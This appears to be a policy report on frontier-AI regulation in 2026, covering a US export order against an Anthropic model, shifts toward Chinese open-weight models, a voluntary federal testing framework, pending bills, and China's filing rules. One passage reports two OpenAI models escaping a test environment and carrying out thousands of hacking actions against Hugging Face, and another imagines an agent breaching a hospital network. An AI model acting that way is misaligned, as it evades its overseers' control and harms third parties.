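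Some of the model's answers might also count as controlled technology. The regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so detailed help with a controlled tool for cyberattacks could qualify. This theory would support a ban on certain answers, but it does not easily support a ban on all use. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that Lutnick's order named the models, not any outputs or the controlled items they might help someone build.

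The order seems to depend on the broadest theory, that any access to the running model is an export. The bureau's own opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 count against this theory. They said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that the opinions were still on the bureau's website in June. In January, the House had also passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the bureau already had that power.

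The department could reply that customers can use distillation to copy a model's abilities from its answers, so access gradually gives away the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay counters this by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, but under the regulations, giving a foreign person that version inside the United States is still not a deemed export. The bureau has also said that merely potential access to technology is not a release. These are good reasons to doubt the order's legality, though courts often defer to the executive on national security.

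Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The department lifted the order a week later. Kessler's testimony in July suggests that the bureau still believes it can act the same way.

If the department's theory is right, the department can cut off foreign users of any American closed model by letter, but it can't do the same for published models. If the theory is wrong, these rules don't stop foreign use of either kind of model, and the government would need a new law to do so.

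### What the usage data show

Few customers had come to depend on Fable 5 in three days. In its first four days, Fable 5 received 22 requests for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8 through Vercel, a company that routes requests from business applications to AI models, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). Most of those customers could go back to Opus 4.8.

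They also had a new open-weight alternative. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* reports that Z.ai began rolling out GLM-5.2 the day after the order. Z.ai posted the model's weights on 16 June under the MIT licence. Vercel puts its price at about a fifth of Opus 4.8's.

The most detailed figures come from OpenRouter, the marketplace for model access. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) calculated each developer's share of the tokens that users sent to models there:

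| Developer | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Z.ai (GLM) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |

The zeros for Z.ai are misleading because the row seems to count only GLM-5.2. An older model, GLM-5.1, handled about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, which would be nearly 2% of the traffic.

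*Quantitative Analysis* concludes that GLM took most of the share that Anthropic lost. The figures are consistent with this but do not prove it, because they do not track individual customers. DeepSeek lost more share than Anthropic over the month, and Google lost about a third of its share, although no order applied to either. Anthropic's weekly traffic fell by only 0.3 trillion tokens between the launch week and the end of June, while GLM-5.2's rose from nothing to about 2.1 trillion. If Anthropic had kept its launch-week share of the growing total, it would have had about a trillion more tokens. Even if all of those went to GLM-5.2, they would account for only about half of its traffic.

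From 13 to 15 June, after Fable 5 was shut down but before GLM-5.2 reached OpenRouter, daily traffic to GLM-5.1 stayed below its usual level, even on the Monday. It jumped on 16 June, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2. So the shutdown alone did not send users to Z.ai, though it may have made them more eager to try GLM-5.2.

Open-weight models' share of tokens on Vercel's gateway rose from 11% in April to 29% in June and 36% in July, but the export order does not explain most of this growth. The figures count only four Chinese developers that serve their own models. Most of the growth up to June came from DeepSeek, whose cheap models took over high-volume work, and it had begun before the order.

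Anthropic's position hardly changed. It had 32% of Vercel's tokens in May, according to Host Hunters' repost of Vercel's report for that month, and the same share in June. Its share of spending fell from 65% to 61%, then returned to 65% in July. Open-weight models also more than doubled their share of spending in July, to nearly 9%, because of GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's new Kimi K3. But according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), Google, which had faced no shutdown, accounted for most of the leading closed labs' loss.

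When Fable 5 returned, its daily traffic on Vercel's gateway went back almost exactly to its level before the order. Nine in ten of the teams that used it in July had not used it before. The original users may have left, or they may all have returned. If 100 teams had used the model in June and all of them were among 1,000 teams using it in July, nine in ten of the July teams would still be new.

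American businesses as a whole did not abandon Anthropic either. The payments company Ramp tracks which AI services its business customers pay for. Its *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* put Anthropic's share of businesses at 42.4% in June, up 1.4 percentage points, and its *Cracks in the AI Thesis* put it at 43.5% in July. Among businesses that spend money on AI, the share paying for platforms that offer open-weight models also rose, from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July, according to Ramp data reported by Fortune (2026). However, a company can pay for both, and one that kept its Anthropic subscription but moved half its work to GLM-5.2 would still count as an Anthropic customer in Ramp's data.

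These three sources mostly cover developers and American companies, but the order was aimed at foreigners. A European government ministry that decided to stop relying on American models would barely show up in these sources.

### Predictions and anecdotes

Many commentators expected a larger shift than these data show. Z.ai's shares rose by more than 30% on the first trading day after the order, and an analyst quoted in Shen (2026), *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, took this as a sign that investors saw an opening for the company. But Z.ai was launching its new model at the same time, and a share price reflects investors' expectations rather than what customers have done.

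Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, quotes consultants who predicted that companies and governments would consider models from outside the United States, including Chinese open-weight ones. The article shows that those models were already attracting interest. In the week before the article appeared, the four most used models on OpenRouter all came from Chinese companies. Gordon also reports that Japan was considering OpenAI for its cyber defences, which would replace one closed American supplier with another.

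Some individual developers said they liked GLM-5.2 after trying it, while others complained that its reasoning went in circles. Chen and Soni of Reuters reported that Snowflake's chief executive praised it, but neither they nor Gordon named a company that replaced Fable 5 with it. Chen and Soni also reported on 2 July that GLM-5.2 ranked above Anthropic's models on OpenRouter. That can only be true if Anthropic's models are counted individually, because together they still had more than twice GLM-5.2's traffic.

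Tiezhen Wang, formerly of the model-hosting company Hugging Face, said that large companies usually take several months to change AI systems. At that pace, an 18-day order would have ended before most of them could switch. The analyst Poe Zhao expected companies to send some of their work to GLM-5.2 while still using OpenAI or Anthropic. The usage data fit Zhao's forecast best.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) notes that the government had also asked OpenAI, another closed lab, to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Customers therefore had fewer sources for the newest American models in late June, which may partly explain any move to open-weight models. The government has since turned to a voluntary framework for testing models before release.

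### Access and development

The order restricted who could use two finished models, but it did not stop Anthropic from training new ones or reduce the company's computing power. It kept Anthropic's foreign employees from using both models until 26 June, which may have slowed some research, but two weeks is a short time in frontier model development. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days of the order, so it must have done nearly all the work beforehand. The case can therefore help show how customers react when a closed model becomes unavailable, but it provides almost no evidence on whether open developers would take the lead if a rule stopped closed labs from training stronger models.

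## Federal testing of frontier models in the United States

As of December 2026, no federal law requires developers to test an AI model before releasing it. The Trump administration's voluntary testing framework, completed in August 2026, leaves out open-weight models. Members of Congress have proposed stricter rules, including the MONITOR Act, which would require government approval before release, and the SAFE AI Act, which would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

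### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and to design a voluntary process for examining the strongest models before release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models".

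The order sets no compute threshold and instead covers models based on their hacking ability. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could be covered if it was good enough at hacking, while a much larger model that was poor at hacking would not be, even if it could give expert help with a biological weapon.

Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model is covered, and can then give officials access for up to 30 days before passing the model to "other trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. This assumes that the government gets the model first, selected defenders next and the public last. A developer that publishes its weights on the first day skips the middle stage, though the order does not stop it from showing the model to officials beforehand. Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 shows that open developers can also release models in stages.

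The order does not mention open weights, but one clause provides that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. Posting weights is a form of publication. However, the clause limits only what officials can do under that section. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict two Anthropic models.

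### Which models the framework covers

On 4 August, officials presented the framework to companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The officials did not publish it, so outsiders know about it only from people who attended the meetings or heard about them.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. The framework excludes open models and adds that nothing in it should be interpreted as restricting them after release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports the exclusion, citing three people familiar with the policy.

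Reports differ on whether the exemption covers all open models or only American ones. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) and the Chinese state news agency Xinhua describe an exemption for open models made by US companies. Neither Axios nor Dahlkamp and colleagues mention this limit. The difference matters little for now because, according to Ramkumar, the framework asks only the makers of closed American models to submit anything, so Chinese open models fall outside it either way. The difference would matter if officials later used the framework's definitions in a binding rule, because an exemption for American models alone would leave Chinese open models subject to that rule.

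Ramkumar expects the framework to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google most. Meta and SpaceX, which also develop large models, might not have to take part. During the review, a company would limit its own employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form.

Companies face no legal penalty for skipping the review, but executives told Ramkumar that doing so would be risky, especially if safety concerns came up later. OpenAI delayed its newest models while officials finished the framework. The exemption therefore matters to open developers even though the review is voluntary, because it also frees them from informal pressure to delay releases.

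### Reasons for the exemption and objections to it

The White House has not published its reasons. People outside the government have offered several, and they don't all point the same way.

One explanation is that the framework depends on cooperation, and a Chinese company has little reason to seek the US government's goodwill. In Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy says the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen" (Qwen is Alibaba's family of open models). This explains why the framework leaves out Chinese models, but not why it leaves out models from American companies such as Nvidia, which could cooperate as easily as Google.

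The exemption makes a difference only for open models strong enough for the framework to cover. Dahlkamp and colleagues noted that in August open models did not yet match the abilities of the top American closed models. If so, a test for state-of-the-art hacking would have caught few open models even without the exemption. This is a better explanation for why American open models were exempted, but it also implies that exempting the weaker ones was unnecessary.

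Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition. Industry may also have influenced the exemption. Mitchell reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and two cabinet secretaries the week before the presentation. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) adds that Nvidia staff took part in the 4 August meetings. Neither report shows that Nvidia asked for the exemption or that officials granted it for that reason.

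Recent incidents may have drawn attention to closed labs as well. In July, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which counted 17,600 hacking actions over five days. The framework would do little to prevent a repeat, because companies are supposed to submit nearly finished models and the escape happened during OpenAI's internal testing.

The main objection to the exemption is that testing before release matters most for a model that nobody can withdraw. If Rowan, the invented open-weight model from California, were better at hacking than any other model, the reported definition would still exclude it from the framework because its developer planned to publish the weights. An equally capable closed model would go through review, even though its developer could add filters or shut it down later.

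Open release also makes the 30 days more useful to defenders. The executive order set up a clearinghouse in which companies and agencies find software flaws and coordinate repairs. With early access to Rowan, they could look for flaws it could exploit and fix some before criminals had the same model without safeguards.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser who co-wrote *Red Teaming AI Policy*, thought the exemption could help Chinese open-source companies, which the administration probably did not want. The exemption seems likely to help them only if the review delays closed models enough for customers to notice. A wait of up to 30 days is short, and models already on sale stay available during it.

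### Secrecy and later changes

Officials said they were keeping the framework secret for national security reasons and because it was still changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the tests but saw none for hiding how the programme works. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a public records request for the framework.

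The framework's secrecy is a particular problem for open developers. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a letter from more than 25 groups on the left and right asking the White House to publish the framework. Officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the talks. Small developers therefore cannot check how the framework defines the open models it exempts. They may not know, for example, whether a model whose licence has a revenue clause like Kimi K3's would count as open, or whether a model offered through an API for two months before its weights are posted would count as closed during those months.

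The exemption may also be temporary. Officials told companies at the August meeting that they might extend the framework to open models, and Xinhua reports that open models that make a leap in capability could face review later. The framework's text was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. While it remains unpublished, officials can change the exemption without telling the public.

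The administration has since asked for more than testing. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They also describe the administration's current approach as, in effect, approval before release. If they are right, closed labs already face something close to a licence requirement, despite the promise in the order that there would be none.

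### The bills in Congress

None of the federal bills is law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The table shows where the main bills stood in early December.

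| Proposal | Status | Power over a model | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Original introduced in the House in July; revised since | Government could block dangerous models | Kept |
| MONITOR Act | Announced in the Senate on 3 December | Approval required before release | Kept |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, not introduced | Emergency power to stop a model; possible limits on capability growth | Kept |
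| Senate negotiators' draft | Reported in September | Government could block unsafe models | Overridden |
| Anthropic's draft | Circulated privately, leaked in October | Government could block a model through a court | Some overridden |

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

The Great American AI Act is a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June with four colleagues. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws.

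The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft's definitions with those in the California and New York laws. The compute threshold is not among the three notable differences it lists, which suggests that the draft also set the threshold at 10^26 operations. One difference would have helped some open developers, because the draft counted a company as a frontier developer only if it had more than $50 million in revenue. A laboratory that gave its models away and earned little would have had none of a frontier developer's duties, however strong its models were.

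On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four others introduced the draft's frontier provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) gives its number as H.R. 9925. The July text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and drops the revenue condition for ordinary frontier developers. It keeps financial conditions for two higher tiers, both measured over the previous 36 months:

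- A large frontier developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish a safety framework and follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year.
- A very large frontier developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion. Outside verification organisations, licensed by the Commerce Department, also assess whether it has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.

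Rowan's developer earns $2 billion a year, or $6 billion over 36 months, which is enough revenue for the top tier. To qualify, it must also have spent $10 billion on AI. If it had spent $3 billion, it would count as large but not very large, and no verification organisation would assess it.

The bill's definitions contain no exemption for open-weight models, and "deploy" covers open release, as it does in California's law. The bill also lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification", meaning a significant change in deployment that requires a new risk assessment. A company that had sold API access to Rowan for six months could not rely on its old assessment alone when it posted the weights. If it instead published the weights on the first day, the ordinary duties for a new model would apply, because there would be no earlier deployment to modify.

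For very large developers, the verification organisations could become a stronger check on open release than the text suggests. They would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department would have to revoke an organisation's licence if models it had verified fell short, unless the organisation had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. Because developers can fix a closed model after release but must fix an open one beforehand, a cautious verifier would have good reason to demand more before an open model's weights were released.

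The July bill would not cover open models below the threshold. The official in charge could raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it. If someone published a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, Congress would have to amend the law to cover similar models in the future. The European Commission, by contrast, can designate a smaller model individually.

Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues describe the revised version as the least prescriptive of the three leading proposals, with no binding federal safety standards, though it would let the government block dangerous models. It also leaves stronger state laws in place, whereas the sponsors of the July version wanted uniform national rules. Officials could stop an open release only by acting before the weights are public, so the developer would have to notify them in time. A report filed on release day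 would be too late.

### The MONITOR Act and approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model.

The act's definition of release would determine whether it binds a developer that publishes weights. If the act used the FRONTIER Act's definition of deployment, posting the weights would need approval just as opening an API would. An exemption for open models would largely defeat the act, because a developer that was refused approval could still release the model to the public by publishing its weights, though it would lose most of its revenue from the model.

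Even if the act treated open-weight and closed models alike, a regulator would probably treat them differently. It could approve a closed model on conditions, such as a limit on the number of users in the first month, monitoring for misuse, and withdrawal if something went wrong. None of these conditions works for weights that anyone can copy. The regulator would have to decide once, allowing for everything that users might later do to the model, including removing its safeguards. It would therefore have good reason to refuse open release of some models that it would allow behind an API.

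The act could therefore restrict an American developer of open-weight models more than its closed competitors. The developer could respond by offering API access first and applying to publish the weights a year later, when more was known about the model and similar ones were already available. This would delay the release of open models but not prevent it. The developer could also challenge a refusal in court, using the free-speech arguments that courts have considered for encryption code.

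The act would be much harder to enforce against a developer in Hangzhou that posted its weights without approval. Congress could forbid American companies to host unapproved models, which would stop most American use of the largest ones. If the act did not cover hosts, an American developer could wait months for permission while its customers rented an unapproved Chinese model from a data centre in Virginia.

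### The SAFE AI Act and limits on capability growth

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers. In the announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs described civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The announcement gives no compute threshold and does not mention open-weight models.

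A discussion draft followed in early December. According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

These limits would be the most direct restraint in any of the bills because they would slow the development of stronger models as well as their release. They would also work better on open developers than most rules do. A limit that applied during training would take effect before there were finished weights to publish, so it would work even if the developer planned to publish them immediately. Evaluators could also examine an open developer's model while the company still held the only copy.

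Much would depend on whether the government measured growth against each developer's own previous model or against the best existing model. Suppose it scored models on a scale of ability and allowed an increase of 10 points a year. The best closed lab has a model at 80, and an American open developer has one at 60. Under the first rule, they could reach 90 and 70 after a year, and the gap would stay the same. Under the second, the open developer could legally go from 60 to 90 in that year. The first rule would hold back even companies that were not advancing the frontier, while the second would slow only the leaders and let open developers catch up if they had the skill and computing power.

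Open release would also complicate the measurement. Users can raise a model's score by fine-tuning it or connecting it to better tools, so an open model that scores 89 at release might later reach 93. The developer of a closed model can refuse to offer fine-tuning. To enforce the same cap on both, the regulator would have to test how much others could improve an open model and require a margin below the cap.

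The liability rule could burden open developers more than closed ones. If an AI agent running on Rowan broke into a hospital's network against its user's wishes, Rowan's developer might have to pay, even though it had no chance to notice or stop the agent. The developer could argue that the user's changes to the model had caused the harm. A court would then have to decide whether a modified copy was still the developer's model, a question that SB 1047's rules on derivatives were meant to settle.

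Once Rowan's weights were public, the emergency power would have the same weakness as a recall under the EU's AI Act.

Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in July 2027, they would apply from about January 2029. In the meantime, a developer could publish the weights of several generations of models, and those weights could not be recalled. The delay could also encourage a company undecided about open release to publish before the rules began.

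### Duty of care and orders from a court

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, September 2026) describes a draft by Senate negotiators that combines a power to block models with a duty of care and would override state AI laws. As with SB 1047, the duty would be harder for developers of open-weight models to meet if it covered harm from copies that other people had modified.

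Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft of an AI safety bill on 16 October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

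Such a rule would favour a developer that publishes a model's weights on the first day. Before release, the government would have trouble proving an imminent catastrophe from a model that nobody outside the company had used. After release, it might have evidence, but a court order against the developer would no longer remove the model. With a closed model, the government could wait for that evidence and still get an effective order. Lowering the standard of proof before release, only for models whose weights the developer planned to publish, would reduce this problem. Open developers would object that this singled them out.

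### Measures aimed at Chinese open models

The bills mostly regulate developers, and Chinese developers are difficult to regulate from Washington. Officials have therefore considered rules for the American companies that host or use Chinese models. In 2025, according to Axios, the administration weighed an order that would have let companies host these models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. The Commerce Department also considered adding Chinese developers to the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply. Another option was an official advisory discouraging use of the models.

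The Republican chairs of two House committees addressed US companies' use of Chinese open-weight models in a report on 20 November 2026. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) says they named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users. The chairs call the use of these models a security risk and warn that removing them later would take years. They recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models to replace them.

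The report has no legal force. If Congress or the administration adopted its proposal, a company could still download Kimi K3 and use it for private customers, but not for work under a federal contract. This bar would be easier to enforce than a ban on downloading, because the government can require a contractor to certify which models it uses, and a contractor that lies risks losing the contract. The bar might also affect private work, since a company that sells the same software to the army and to banks may not want to maintain two versions.

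The rule would need to specify whether an American model built by fine-tuning a Chinese one counted as Chinese. If it did, contractors would have to find out what each model was built from, which developers do not always disclose. If it didn't, a little fine-tuning would be enough to avoid the ban.

If a brake made American closed models scarce, a contract bar would also prevent contractors from switching to Chinese open models for government work, so they would need American open models. This strengthens the recommendation to build up American open models, which would otherwise rest on industrial policy alone.

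Congress is also considering how to stop Chinese developers from learning from closed American models through distillation. In July, Sen. Adam Schiff and three colleagues from both parties introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026) describes the bill as a way for AI labs and security researchers to share information about distillation attacks and coordinate their responses. The bill would not restrict the use of open weights, but it could make strong open-weight models harder to produce for developers that rely on distillation.

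### A safe harbour in exchange for open weights

The leading labs want a safe harbour from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats without being sued for acting as a cartel. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published in October 2026, proposes that a lab claiming this protection should have to release capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation.

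The Institute argues that developers choose Chinese models partly because American open releases are voluntary and irregular. A start-up that builds on an American open model cannot count on that model having a successor. Regular releases would let it plan ahead, and competition among hosts would keep the price close to the cost of computing. The Institute also cites tests by the US government's AI standards centre in which DeepSeek's models were easier to hijack or jailbreak than American ones.

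The plan's weakest point is its reliance on the risk evaluation to prevent dangerous releases. An evaluator can test a model against the attacks known at the time, but the weights stay public while methods for modifying them improve. A release schedule adds pressure to pass the model, because a lab that missed a date might lose its antitrust protection. The Institute could answer that a lab would release a model weaker than its best, and that the extra risk is small if a Chinese model of similar strength is already available. The evaluator would need to check for every release that such a Chinese model exists.

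The labs have their own reasons to resist the trade. According to the Institute, they keep even their older models closed partly because they fear distillation. Publishing the weights would give Chinese developers a strong American model to build on, and the labs could not cut off access by closing an account. The labs would therefore give away some of what the safe harbour was meant to help them protect. They would also have less reason to accept the trade if Congress passed Schiff's information-sharing bill without requiring them to release weights.

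"Capable" would also need a definition, because a lab could otherwise meet its commitment with a small model that hardly anyone wanted. If the law required each release to come within, say, a year of the lab's best model, it would help competition more but make stronger abilities permanently available.

The release schedule could conflict with a pause in training. Suppose the labs used their new freedom to cooperate on safety and agreed to stop training stronger models for two years. If they kept releasing open versions of their existing models on schedule, the best open model would soon be about as strong as the best closed one, and anyone outside the agreement could build on it. To avoid this, the law would have to let the labs suspend scheduled releases whenever they stopped training stronger models.

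## China's filing rules for generative AI services

China requires companies to file a generative AI service with the internet regulator before they offer it to the public. The rules do not exempt open-weight models. They apply to companies that host such models for the Chinese public, but generally not to labs that only publish weights. As of December 2026, the main rules are still interim ones from 2023, and China has no general AI law.

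### What the Interim Measures cover

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August 2023. Under Article 2, they apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer the public in mainland China a service that produces text, images, audio, video or other content. They do not apply to companies, universities and other bodies that research, develop or use the technology without offering the public such a service. The law firm Han Kun (2023) takes this to exclude research and internal applications. A Shanghai bank that runs an open-weight model only for its own staff is therefore outside the Measures.

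Article 22 defines a provider as an organisation or individual that uses generative AI to provide these services, "including providing generative AI services through programmable interfaces and other means". Selling API access to the public therefore counts as providing a service, even without a chat interface.

The Measures mention neither open source nor weights. Publishing weights is arguably not a service under the Measures, because the lab only provides a file and the people who download it generate the content on their own machines. The duties in the Measures also assume a continuing relationship with users. Providers must sign service agreements with registered users, protect what users type, stop the generation of illegal content and suspend people who break the law. A lab cannot do these things for copies of a model that it does not run.

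The words "other means" leave the regulator some room to argue that a free download is also a service. The national safety standard for these services, in force since November 2025, includes rules for models that run on a user's device. They require the provider to activate the service through an official channel, screen the output, keep logs and send updates. No developer could do all this for an ordinary weights file, so applying the rules to all downloads would in effect ban open release. The regulator has instead used the on-device category for finished phone services, and Chinese labs continue to publish weights openly.

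China's older rules on "deep synthesis" create a smaller uncertainty. 解, 任 and 周 (2026) explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* that these rules, which cover AI-generated text, sound and images, require technical supporters as well as service providers to file their algorithms. A lab whose weights power someone else's chatbot arguably gives technical support. But the rules concern internet services in China, and a lab with no dealings with the chatbot's operator could argue that it supports no particular service.

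### How a company files

Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Officials apply this phrase broadly. In spring 2024, Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, which draws on those interviews, reports that the requirements generally covered all public chatbots and image generators, and sometimes products meant only for businesses.

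The regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which has a national office and provincial ones. A public chatbot usually goes through these steps:

1. The company registers its algorithm, describing its type and purpose and attaching a self-assessment. This step dates from 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which let companies register up to ten working days after launch. Lawyers told Bit Wise that it was largely a formality.
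2. It then prepares the stricter filing for large models. It tests its own model and writes a security report, to which it attaches its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. It gives the provincial CAC office accounts on the unreleased service. Testers try the model, and if the results do not satisfy the CAC, the company fine-tunes the model and submits it again. This can take several rounds.
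4. Once the CAC accepts the filing, the service can launch, and the national office adds it to a public list.
5. After launch, the company displays the model's name and filing number, and repeats its own safety assessment after any major update.

The Measures mention only the algorithm filing. The second, stricter procedure developed in practice, and Bit Wise's sources disagreed on some details, including whether provincial offices run the tests or pass the documents to Beijing. One lawyer pointed out that a company cannot really fail the process because it can adjust the model and try again, though this may take some companies a long time.

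### The test questions

*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) sets out detailed test requirements. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued it as national standard GB/T 45654-2025. "GB/T" marks it as a recommended standard, but its introduction lists support for filing among its purposes, so a company that ignores it can expect difficulty with filing.

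The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, and nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial wrongdoing, violations of individual rights, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. Its suggested assessment method has these thresholds:

| Test | Size | Passing result |
|---|---|---|
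| Safety of answers, checked by people | At least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Safety of answers, checked by software | At least 1,000 questions from the same bank | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 300 from a bank of 500 or more | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 300 from a bank of 500 or more | It refuses at most 5% |
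| Training data, checked by people | At least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |

With the minimum sample sizes, a model can give up to 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass the first test. It must also refuse at least 285 of the 300 forbidden questions and no more than 15 of the 300 permitted ones. The last test stops a company from passing by making its model refuse anything political, because the permitted questions must include some about China's political system, history and national heroes.

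A company that builds on another developer's open-weight model can run the question tests as easily as that developer can. The training-data checks are harder because few developers of open-weight models publish their data. The standard makes the service provider responsible for these checks, with no exception for providers that did not train the model. Such a provider can document its own fine-tuning data, but for the original training data it depends on the developer's help or the regulator's tolerance.

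### The lighter registration and the latest totals

If an application directly calls a model that has already been filed, its operator only has to register with the local CAC office instead of completing a full filing. A travel company that adds a chatbot to its website through a filed model's API would use this route.

The latest figures come from the CAC (国家网信办) notice of 20 November 2026, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the end-of-2025 figures, and Bit Wise gives the count for August 2024.

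| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 190 | Not given |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Filings rose from about 37 a month in 2025 to about 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. Registrations rose faster, from about 28 a month to 52, so a growing share of new entrants build on models that another company has filed. The totals do not separate open-weight from closed models. They also leave out companies that are still waiting or have given up, because the CAC publishes only successful filings.

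Filing seems to have become faster, at least in Beijing. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports that filing takes two months on average, according to the Beijing government, and that 216 models had been filed in the city by late February.

### Whether a service may use an unfiled model

For a short time, Chinese guidance tied open weights to the filing system. In February 2024, TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards, issued *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a technical document for companies preparing to file. Providers that built a service on a third party's foundation model were supposed to use one that had been filed with the regulator. A start-up following this guidance could not have run a public chatbot on Meta's Llama 2 unless somebody had filed that model in China.

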